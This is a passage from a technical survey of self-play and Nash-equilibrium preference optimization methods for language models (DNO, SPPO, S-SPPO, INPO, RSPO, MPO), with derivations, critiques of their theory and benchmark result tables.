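Rosset and colleagues give three theoretical results for DNO. One of them, which follows from SPO's theorem, is that the average of DNO's policies approaches the equilibrium if each round reaches its target. They expect errors in individual rounds to add to the final error but do not prove it.

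They also show that each exact step produces a policy that beats the previous one. The target $\pi^*_{t+1}$ maximizes $P(\pi\succ\pi_t) - \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$. Leaving the policy unchanged would score ½, so

$$P(\pi^*_{t+1}\succ\pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement and offer it as a reason not to worry that only the average converges. That reason doesn't hold when preferences are cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays paper beats one that mostly plays rock, and one that mostly plays scissors beats the paper policy. Each policy beats the one before it, but the scissors policy loses to the rock policy.

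The remaining result bounds the error in a single round. If the model can represent the target policy, the squared distance between the trained policy and the target shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The bound also contains a factor for how well the pairs cover the responses that the target and the trained policy would give, which is a reason to sample from the current model or something close to it.

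### How the practical version differs

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran departs from this theory in several ways. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning on an instruction dataset called Orca-2. They divided the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback into three parts, one for each round. Each round then worked as follows:

- The current model wrote five answers to each prompt. An answer from GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers call the gold answer, joined them as a sixth.
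- GPT-4 Turbo read all six together and rated each on a six-point scale.
- Only answers rated 5 or 6 could be winners. The loser had to be at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner was the model's own answer.
- Pairs from earlier rounds went back into the training set, up to 30% from the previous round and 15% from the one before, so that the model would not return to old mistakes.
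- The model trained on these pairs with the plain DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

The plain DPO loss sets $z$ to 1 for every pair, although in theory $z$ can't exceed 0.73, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Rosset and colleagues justify the change by noting that multiplying the rewards by a constant and dividing $\eta$ by the same constant leaves the target policy unchanged. With a large enough constant, $z$ approaches 1 for any pair with a clear winner. They drop pairs with close ratings, which would need a constant so large that it weakens the error bound. In a separate test of this filter, DPO on the 42,000 clearest UltraFeedback pairs reached a win rate of 11.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000.

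Munos and colleagues showed that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by how often they beat the policy that generated the data, which is another reason to expect the DPO loss to work here. If every pair came from the model's own samples, with none filtered out, each round of DPO would therefore favour responses in the same order as the multiplicative weights step, though by different amounts. Once every response the model gives wins exactly half the time, the fitted scores are all equal and the model stops changing. So repeated DPO with a moving reference can stay at the equilibrium, unlike online DPO with a fixed one, but it can also circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

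Rosset and colleagues present DNO as a way to handle cyclic preferences, but GPT-4 Turbo gave each answer a single score, so the preferences among the six answers to a prompt could not form a cycle. They describe GPT-4 Turbo as a best-effort general preference model because it sees all the answers side by side, and its ratings did depend on the other answers. The average rating of the gold answers fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds, although the gold answers had not changed. DNO's practical version thus uses the game as a training procedure and does not test whether modelling cycles helps.

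It is also only partly self-play, because just over half of the new training pairs over the three rounds compared the model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. The rest compared two of the model's own answers.

### Results and the comparison with SPIN

Rosset and colleagues compared DNO with several alternatives that started from the same model. They implemented SPIN themselves, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the demonstrations. In DNO-Restrictive, GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers as usual, but the researchers kept only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's own answer won. DNO-Lookahead pooled the pairs from all three rounds of DNO and trained the starting model on them in one pass. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0.

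| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Supervised training on winning answers | 11.62 | 7.96 | 1,420 | 6.92 |
| DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs | 19.49 | 18.22 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN, 3 rounds | 16.18 | 16.13 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive, 3 rounds | 21.61 | 19.21 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
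| DNO-Lookahead | 18.58 | 18.28 | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, 3 rounds | 22.59 | 24.97 | 2,228 | 7.48 |
| DNO with ten times the prompts, 6 rounds | 33.05 | 34.38 | 2,683 | 6.97 |

The comparison supports the objection to SPIN always labeling the demonstration as better. By the last round of DNO, the model's answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 64% of the new pairs. SPIN would have marked all those answers as losers. In the corresponding round of DNO-Restrictive, only 9,900 pairs met the rating requirements with GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the winner, while SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000.

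Rosset and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to learn from comparisons in which its own answer beats the teacher's. The raw win rates support this, with DNO at 24.97% and DNO-Restrictive at 19.21%. But DNO's answers were 24% longer, and correcting for length shrinks its lead from 5.8 points to 1.0. DNO-Restrictive differs from SPIN in rating the answers and dropping the bad pairs, which was worth 5.4 points after the same correction. Most of DNO's length-corrected gain over SPIN therefore came from using a judge. On MT-Bench, SPIN scored slightly higher than DNO.

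Answer length was a problem throughout. The starting model's answers to the training prompts averaged 162 words. The average rose to 671 after one round of DNO and fell to 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues regard the jump as wasted computation, used to optimize a spurious signal.

The highest score, 33.05%, came from a larger run with about 600,000 prompts in six rounds. Rosset and colleagues reported it as the best result for any 7-billion-parameter model at the time. On MT-Bench, the same run peaked at 7.42 after the second round and finished at 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval more than doubled between the second round and the last. Rosset and colleagues trusted AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. But GPT-4 Turbo rated the training answers, wrote the gold answers, wrote the answers that AlpacaEval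 compares against, and judged that comparison. A model trained this way would learn GPT-4 Turbo's particular preferences along with anything that people would also like, and AlpacaEval cannot separate the two.

Results on the Open LLM Leaderboard were mixed too. DNO's average rose from 65.2 to 67.5, mostly because its TruthfulQA score rose from 48.9 to 60.6. Its score on GSM8K, a school maths test, fell from 63.5 to 54.2. SPIN lowered the GSM8K score further, to 44.8, although it had raised it in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, which began with a much weaker model.

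## May 2024: Self-play preference optimization (SPPO)

In May 2024, a month after DNO, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Carnegie Mellon University released self-play preference optimization (SPPO). Three of them had worked on SPIN. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to play the same game as Swamy and colleagues' SPO, but without reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which are hard to run stably on large language models. SPPO works in a few large rounds, as DNO does, but unlike DNO it needs no answers from a stronger model, and its loss gives each response its own target instead of comparing responses in pairs.

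### From the update to the loss

SPPO aims for the same multiplicative weights step as DNO, here with the normalizing constant written out:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives the change that each response should undergo:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

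DNO and REBEL cancel $\log Z_t$ by subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another. Wu and colleagues keep $\log Z_t$ and train the network to predict the right-hand side, minimizing the squared difference between the two sides averaged over responses drawn from $\pi_t$. If the network can fit every response exactly, the result is the multiplicative weights step.

Training requires an estimate of the win rate $P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$. For each prompt, the current model writes $K = 5$ responses, and a preference model compares them in pairs. The estimate for each response is its average probability of beating the five, with the comparison against itself counted as a tie. Estimates therefore range from $\tfrac12/5 = 0.1$, for a response certain to lose to the other four, to $(4+\tfrac12)/5 = 0.9$, for one certain to beat them all.

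The term $\log Z_t$ is harder to estimate because it averages exponentials, and when $\eta$ is large a few responses with the highest win rates dominate the average. Wu and colleagues describe how to estimate it from extra samples, but in their experiments they replace it with $\eta/2$. This gives the loss they actually use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

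A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

### What replacing log Z costs

The constant $\eta/2$ is always a lower bound. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average:

$$Z_t(x) \;\ge\; e^{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}[P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)]} = e^{\eta/2}.$$

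The last step holds because a policy's responses have an average win rate of $P(\pi_t\succ\pi_t) = ½$ against that policy. So $\log Z_t \ge \eta/2$, with equality only when every response the policy gives has a win rate of ½ against the policy as a whole. Individual pairs of responses don't have to tie. For example, an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors has $\log Z_t = \eta/2$, although no two different moves draw.

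Averaging the exact update over responses from $\pi_t$ shows how large the gap is:

$$\log Z_t(x) - \frac{\eta}{2} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}).$$

The error is the distance that the exact step would move the policy, so the shortcut is accurate for small steps and poor for large ones. The simplified targets also average zero over the policy's own responses. Only an unchanged policy could have an average log ratio of zero, because the average under $\pi_t$ is minus the KL divergence between $\pi_t$ and the new policy.

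Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often and the first always beats the second. Their win rates against the policy are 0.75 and 0.25. With $\eta = 1$, $\log Z_t$ is 0.531, close to the 0.5 that SPPO uses. The exact update raises the first answer's log probability by 0.219, and SPPO's target is an increase of 0.25. With $\eta = 1000$, $\log Z_t$ is 749.3, compared with SPPO's 500. The exact update raises the first answer's log probability by 0.69, from a probability of 50% to almost 100%. SPPO's target is an increase of 250, which no policy can reach because a probability can't exceed 1.

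Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that one response wins each comparison outright and that either is equally likely to win. Every response's win rate then approaches ½ as the number of samples grows. Under this assumption no response is better than any other, so there is nothing to learn. They add that other models of human preference would require different constants.

### Fixing the level as well as the gap

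Wu and colleagues compare their loss with earlier ones using two quantities. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, let

$$a = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, a winner that always wins and a loser that always loses, the three losses for the pair are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO:}&\quad -\log\sigma(a-b),\\
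\text{IPO:}&\quad (a-b-1)^2,\\
\text{SPPO:}&\quad \big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap $a - b$. If $a = -2$ and $b = -3$, the gap is 1 and the IPO loss is zero, yet the winner has become about seven times less likely and the loser about twenty times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. SPPO's loss at this point is 12.5. It reaches zero only at $a = ½$ and $b = -½$, where the winner has become more likely and the loser less likely.

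A little algebra makes the relation to IPO exact:

$$\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2 = \tfrac12\,(a-b-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(a+b)^2.$$

SPPO's loss for the pair is half the IPO loss plus a penalty that pulls the average of the two log ratios toward zero. If each prompt had comparisons among very many responses, the requirement that probabilities add up to one would fix this average without the penalty. But training data usually contain only one pair per prompt, so a pairwise loss leaves the average unconstrained. Wu and colleagues cite Pal and others, who show that pairwise losses can widen the gap between the two responses without making the preferred one more likely.

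IPO and SPPO both lead to the multiplicative weights step when the opponent is the current policy and the data are unlimited, so the extra term does not come from the game, and the two methods differ in how they behave on sparse data. The extra term also depends on the shortcut, since the exact update would centre the log ratios somewhat below zero.

### Large steps, three rounds

SPPO's theorem covers the version of the loss with the exact $\log Z_t$. It assumes that the network can represent each round's solution and that training finds it. With $\bar\pi_T$ for the equal mixture of the policies from all $T$ rounds and a step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$,

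$$\max_\pi P(\pi\succ\bar\pi_T) - \min_\pi P(\bar\pi_T\succ\pi) = O(1/\sqrt{T}).$$

The first term is the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the mixture, and the second is the mixture's worst win rate against any opponent. Both equal ½ at the equilibrium. The proof slightly modifies Freund and Schapire's, and the result is essentially the average-iterate guarantee that Swamy and colleagues had proved for SPO.

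The experiments are far from these conditions. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and reported scores for each round's model, not for a mixture. The model card for a later release, UCLA-AGI's *Gemma-2-9B-It-SPPO-Iter3*, gives $\eta$ as 1000. For three rounds over responses of 100 tokens, the step size from Freund and Schapire's bound is about 3, and even with that step size the bound guarantees nothing.

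At $\eta = 1000$, a response with a 90% win rate has a log-ratio target of $1000 \times 0.4 = 400$, so its probability should grow by a factor of about $10^{174}$. This is usually impossible. A 400-token answer whose tokens each had about a 50% chance has a log probability of −277, so even a model that always gave that answer would have a log ratio of only 277. The matching target of −400 for the worst response can be reached, but only by making each of its 400 tokens nearly three times less likely.

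An exact step this large would also make cycles worse. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, would play almost only paper after one exact step and almost only scissors after the next.

Training stays well short of its targets because it is brief. According to UCLA-AGI's card, the run made a single pass over the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. As long as the log ratio is tiny compared with the target, the gradient of the squared error is nearly

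$$-2\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Each step then raises the log probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers that of the others, in proportion to how far their win rates are from ½. In this regime $\eta$ multiplies every gradient by the same constant, so the learning rate and the number of steps, no longer $\eta$, determine where training ends, much as they did for SPIN with its very small $\lambda$.

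Wu and colleagues reach a similar interpretation through policy gradients. They show that the gradient of the KL-regularized RLHF objective has the form of a squared-error gradient, with SPPO's win rate in place of the reward. They call SPPO a semi-online variant of the policy gradient method because its samples come from the model at the start of the round, while ordinary policy gradients draw new samples at every step. In this view, $\frac1\eta\log Z_t$ is a baseline, like the ½ in Nash-MD-PG, and changing it leaves the expected gradient the same as long as the samples come from the policy in training. This helps explain why such a rough replacement for $\log Z_t$ works, although the expected gradient is exactly unchanged only at the start of each round.

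SPPO's loss does not penalize drifting away from the starting model, because each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. *RSPO* (2025) identifies this drift as a problem, since PairRM, the small preference model that SPPO uses, may misjudge text that differs from the starting model's.

### The original results

Wu and colleagues started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were already tuned to follow instructions. They split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts across three rounds and discarded the dataset's responses. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the model and kept the best and worst for training, as judged by PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters. PairRM scores responses in pairs, so its preferences can form cycles.

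They also ran several rounds of DPO and IPO starting from the same Mistral model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average length, in characters, of the third-round model's answers.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, iterated DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, iterated IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 |
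| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 | 2,066 |

These are large gains for a method that used no answers or ratings from a stronger model during training. SPPO was trained with PairRM as the judge and tested with GPT-4 as the judge, so the improvement can't come from learning the test judge's preferences directly, as it could with DNO.

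The SPPO loss's contribution is less clear. About two thirds of Mistral's gain came in the first round, when SPPO, DPO and IPO scored within about a point of each other, so most of the gain came from sampling several answers and training on PairRM's choices, whatever the loss. SPPO pulled ahead in rounds two and three, while IPO's score fell in both and DPO's rose slightly, then fell.

The company Snorkel had also trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and PairRM, and its model scored 26.39. That is 2.1 points below SPPO and 4.1 points above Wu and colleagues' own third round of DPO, so the two implementations of repeated DPO differed more from each other than Snorkel's did from SPPO.

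Other benchmarks showed smaller or less steady gains. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round of SPPO, then rose to 7.49 and 7.59 in the next two. The final gain of 0.08 points out of ten is tiny for a test with 80 questions, and Snorkel's model scored 7.58. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, SPPO raised Mistral's score from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's model.

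Scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard declined in the later rounds for SPPO, DPO and IPO. Wu and colleagues suggest that fitting human preferences, as simulated by PairRM, may sometimes make a model worse at other tasks. Their introduction describes SPPO's gains across benchmarks as consistent, but that description fits the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results better than the leaderboard or MT-Bench results.

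With PairRM as the judge, SPPO did better than IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO beat it in the third. SPPO's third-round model was therefore not at the equilibrium of PairRM's game, because no policy can win more than half of its comparisons with an equilibrium policy. Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's win to PairRM's bias toward long answers, and IPO's answers were 28% longer. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the equilibrium a questionable goal. If PairRM rewards length, a policy closer to the equilibrium would write longer answers than SPPO's does, and SPPO's better scores from GPT-4 may be partly due to stopping training before that point.

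The Los Angeles group later released Gemma-2-9B models on Hugging Face under the account UCLA-AGI. Their scores rose from 48.70 after the first round to 50.93 after the second and 53.27 after the third. The model card doesn't list the starting model's score, so the gain from the first round can't be calculated from it.

### Are DPO and SPPO the same objective?

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that many game-theoretic methods do not differ from DPO. Its algorithm, Opal, rewrites a preference loss as a sequence of operations on a margin, the difference between the scores of two responses. Two losses count as the same if they reduce to the same standard form. Of the 33 methods Gaikwad examined, ten fell into DPO's class, including SPPO, Nash-MD and DNO. Gaikwad tells practitioners that switching from DPO to SPPO "does not change the optimization target".

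SPPO's squared loss has no margin. It gives each response its own target, computed from win rates without assuming that responses have hidden scores. Gaikwad's worked example omits this loss and starts from a margin, described as a simplification of SPPO, whose terms can be rearranged into DPO's margin. The accompanying text also incorrectly describes SPPO as relying on Bradley-Terry comparisons between pairs.

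In the earlier comparison, DPO's loss is 0.313 both at $a = ½$, $b = -½$ and at $a = -2$, $b = -3$, because the margin $a - b$ is the same. SPPO's loss is zero at the first point and 12.5 at the second. It therefore depends on more than the margin, and no rewriting of the kind Opal uses can turn one loss into the other. On a single pair with a fixed winner, widening the margin always lowers DPO's loss, while SPPO's loss reaches its minimum at finite values of $a$ and $b$.

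Gaikwad's classification is also inconsistent. It puts IPO in a different class from DPO, although their formulas differ only in that IPO squares the gap's distance from a target where DPO uses a logistic function. By that standard, SPPO should also be outside DPO's class because it uses squares. But Gaikwad defines equivalence as giving the same ranking of responses. Under that looser definition, the shape of the loss shouldn't matter, so IPO would belong with DPO.

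Li and colleagues sort the methods differently. In their imitation-learning framework, iterated DPO has a logistic link, and SPPO has a linear link with a squared penalty on the size of the implicit reward. Expanding SPPO's loss for a pair confirms this:

$$\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2 = -(a-b) + a^2 + b^2 + \tfrac12.$$

The first term rewards the gap, and the squares keep both log ratios from growing too large.

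The equivalence claim is partly true, in that an exact round of DPO with unlimited samples from the current policy ranks responses by log ratio in the same order as SPPO does, but the log ratios differ in size. If two responses are equally likely and the first beats the second 90% of the time, the gap between their log ratios is more than five times as large under DPO as the one SPPO aims for. As that win rate approaches 100%, DPO's gap grows without limit, while SPPO's approaches $0.5\eta$.

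The algebra settles whether DPO and SPPO are equivalent. Their different scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments don't settle it by themselves because, as Gaikwad acknowledges, equivalent methods can have different gradients and behave differently in training.

### S-SPPO and the overconfident judge

SPPO's training target scales with the estimated win rate, so the estimates need to be about right in size as well as direction, whereas DPO uses only the direction. In June 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues argued in *S-SPPO* that PairRM's estimates are not accurate enough for this. They used a small text encoder to measure how similar in meaning the winner and loser of each pair were, and compared this with the preference margin, the distance of the estimated win rate from ½. PairRM often gave one response a large margin even when the similarity was above 0.9. With $\eta = 1000$, a margin of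 0.4 between two near-identical answers still produces a target log ratio of 400, and training on such pairs would teach the model to fit accidental differences.

S-SPPO shrinks the margin according to the similarity. Let $S$ be the cosine similarity between the encoder's representations of the winner and the loser, with negative values set to zero. The method replaces each estimated win rate with

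$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big).$$

When the two responses mean completely different things, $S = 0$ and the win rate is unchanged. When they are identical, $S = 1$ and the target is a tie. With $S = 0.9$, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54, and the log-ratio target falls from 400 to 40. The same response is still preferred, but the update toward it is weaker.

An encoder can give two texts a high similarity score even when they differ in an important way, for instance when one maths solution has the wrong sign. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a mistaken similarity score only weakens an update and never reverses it. With Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO scored 78.9% on the maths test GSM8K, against 78.2% for SPPO, so the weaker updates did no visible harm there.

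Pulling many targets toward a tie could leave little training signal for distinguishing between responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore make a second change, called latent repulsion, which is meant to preserve variety by pushing apart the network's internal representations of the winner and loser. It adds a term equal to the inner product of the two final hidden states, after each is scaled to unit length, and training penalizes large values of it.

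They also prove that rescaling the margins keeps the game constant-sum. Similarity is symmetric, so the margins of $y$ over $y'$ and of $y'$ over $y$ shrink by the same factor, and the two win probabilities still add up to one. The usual average-policy guarantee then applies to the rescaled game, which has a different equilibrium from the original. Suppose three answers beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, and two of them are near-duplicates with $S = 0.9$, while the third has no similarity to either. The third answer's equilibrium probability then falls from 33% to about 5%, because the margin between the other two has shrunk. The proof assumes that each pair gets its own factor. In practice the method multiplies a response's average margin over five comparisons by a single factor from the chosen pair, so the training targets don't quite match the payoffs of the game in the proof.

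The main reported gains are modest. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for the third-round Llama-3-8B models under two versions of the judge. Wu and colleagues used the first version.

| Judge | Measure | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Length-controlled | 38.77 | 40.95 |
| GPT-4 | Raw | 39.85 | 46.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 44.79 | 47.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 46.84 | 52.19 |

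With GPT-4 as the judge, S-SPPO's lead falls from 6.7 points to 2.2 after correcting for length, because its answers were longer. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each win rate can be as high as 1.8 points, so a lead of two or three points from one training run per method is suggestive at best. The third-round Mistral model improved by a similar amount, from 28.53 to 30.84. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe 30.84 as double the starting model's length-controlled score, but they compare it with 14.72, the model's raw win rate. Its length-controlled score is 17.11.

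A later paper motivates its method with what it calls a severe collapse in SPPO. Its evidence is that, over three rounds with Llama-3-8B, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. However, SPPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose in every round. Overconfident targets may well slow SPPO down, but these drops are too small to show that the targets make it unstable.

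In their ablation, which removes one component at a time, both parts improved the score. Under the GPT-4 Turbo judge, rescaling the margins alone gave 46.16, latent repulsion alone gave 45.20, and the two together gave 47.46. The baseline with neither, 44.79, comes from the model that Wu and colleagues had released, not from an SPPO model trained in the new code, so the gain includes any effect of differences between the two training setups. Rescaling also lowers nearly all the targets, because two answers to the same prompt are usually similar. Some of its benefit may therefore come from a smaller effective $\eta$. Running plain SPPO with $\eta$ reduced by the average factor would separate that from the effect of similarity.

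## From late 2024: Making the final model converge

The guarantees for SPO, DNO and SPPO cover the average of all policies in a training run, but people use the last one. From late 2024, several groups looked for update rules whose last policy approaches an equilibrium, so that a developer could discard the earlier ones.

### Why the last policy drifts away

A single update in rock-paper-scissors can move a policy further from the equilibrium of equal thirds. If a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then rock wins 50% of the time against it, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%, counting a draw as half a win. A multiplicative weights step with $\eta = 1$ gives 49.8% rock, 28.2% paper and 22.0% scissors. The policy has moved toward paper, the best response to it, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy has risen from 0.057 to 0.061.

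A smaller step would not fix this. An equilibrium $\pi^*$ that uses every move wins exactly half the time against any opponent, and the algebra of the update then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1}).$$

The last term is never negative, so every update that changes the policy also pushes it away from $\pi^*$, and reducing $\eta$ only slows this drift.

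The average of the policies does converge, but using it means keeping every policy. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so an average over 100 policies needs about 1.6 terabytes. Each prompt goes to one of the policies at random, so all 100 have to be available, and two answers in the same conversation may come from models that behave differently. Any method that needs the mixture's probability for a given response has to run every model in it. Training one network to imitate the mixture would avoid this, but it would add another training run and its errors.

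Papers on this problem usually measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which SPPO's theorem bounds. The gap is the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's worst win rate against any opponent. If the strongest opponent wins 55% of the time, the policy's worst win rate is 45% and the gap is 0.1.

### A penalty that pulls the policy back

The regularized game behind Nash-MD offers one remedy, because its KL penalty keeps drawing the policy toward the reference. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), from 2024, applies ordinary mirror descent to that game:

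$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\pi_t)}.$$

With equal thirds as the reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the same step from the same starting policy lowers the KL divergence from 0.057 to 0.050. Nash-MD compares responses with samples from a mixture of two models, while INPO samples only from the current one. INPO trains on pairs of those samples with a squared loss like that of IPO, so it does not need to estimate the win rate of a single response. SPPO does need that estimate, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that getting within 0.1 of the true value can take more than 100 comparisons per response.

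INPO's last policy approaches the regularized equilibrium at a rate of about $1/T$ after $T$ updates. This is a stronger guarantee than mirror descent usually has, and it depends on the extra assumption that the policy stays close to the reference throughout training. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified this assumption and that doing so would not be straightforward. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 28.3% for repeated DPO.

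If the reference is not itself the equilibrium, the penalty shifts the solution away from the equilibrium. Suppose the reference is the rock-heavy policy from the opening example and $\tau = 0.1$. The regularized equilibrium is then about 35% rock, 37% paper and 28% scissors. An opponent who always plays paper beats it 53.3% of the time, down from 62.5% against the reference but still above half. A smaller $\tau$ brings the policy closer to equal thirds but slows convergence.

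KL divergence is also only one way to measure distance from the reference. *RSPO* adds a penalty of any form to SPPO's loss and changes nothing else. The last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty, provided the penalty curves strongly enough and the samples come from the policy being trained. The RSPO experiments trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with PairRM as the judge. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower value means more variety.

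| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 29.97 | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 34.21 | 0.691 |
| Reverse and forward KL together | 35.44 | 0.714 |

Reverse KL, the usual penalty, penalizes the policy for writing things the reference would rarely write, but lets it drop answers that are likely under the reference. It raised win rates, and the answers grew longer as its weight increased. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, penalizes the policy for neglecting anything the reference would write, good or bad. It shortened the answers and lowered the raw win rate. The researchers attribute this drop to forward KL breaking the curvature condition in their theorem, so the best row of the table relies partly on a penalty that the theorem does not cover. The chi-squared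 divergence averages squared probability ratios and severely penalizes large changes, which may be why it gained so little.

The comparison favours RSPO, because its penalty was tuned for each base model while SPPO ran with its default settings. But even when SPPO was extended to nine rounds, its best model was still the third, so the later rounds of unpenalized self-play did not improve the model and may have made it worse. This is consistent with the view that the reference protects the policy from PairRM's mistakes, a benefit unrelated to cycles.

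### Moving the anchor

If the reference pulls the policy off the true equilibrium, one can move the reference. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), solve a regularized game, make its solution the new reference, and solve again. They call the reference a magnet. Within each stage, the update maximizes the win rate minus two penalties, one for distance from the magnet and one for distance from the current policy:

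$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\pi_k) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k).$$

Each update multiplies the distance to the stage's equilibrium by at most $1/(1+\eta\tau)$. This linear convergence can be slow because the theorem requires $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the payoffs change with the policies. With $L = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the largest allowed $\eta$ guarantees a reduction of only about one part in ten thousand per update, so halving the distance can take about 6,900 updates.

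The stages then approach an equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues prove that each new magnet is strictly closer to an equilibrium than the last, but they give no convergence rate. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best opponent's win rate is 62.5% against the first magnet, 53.3% against the second and about 51.5% against the third. COMAL, which Yixin Liu and colleagues proposed in October 2024, has the same outer loop and uses INPO to solve the regularized games.

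Wang and colleagues' implementation differs from this scheme in an important way. To save memory, it freezes the opponent along with the magnet and replaces both with the current policy at the end of each stage. A stage that ran to completion would therefore end at the best reply to the frozen policy,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi_{\text{old}})/\tau},$$

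which is the plain multiplicative weights step with a step size of $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$ it takes the rock-heavy policy to 35% rock, 60% paper and 5% scissors, and an opponent who always plays scissors wins 63% of the time. Real stages stop early, so the model need not swing this far, but the convergence theorem does not describe the algorithm that ran.

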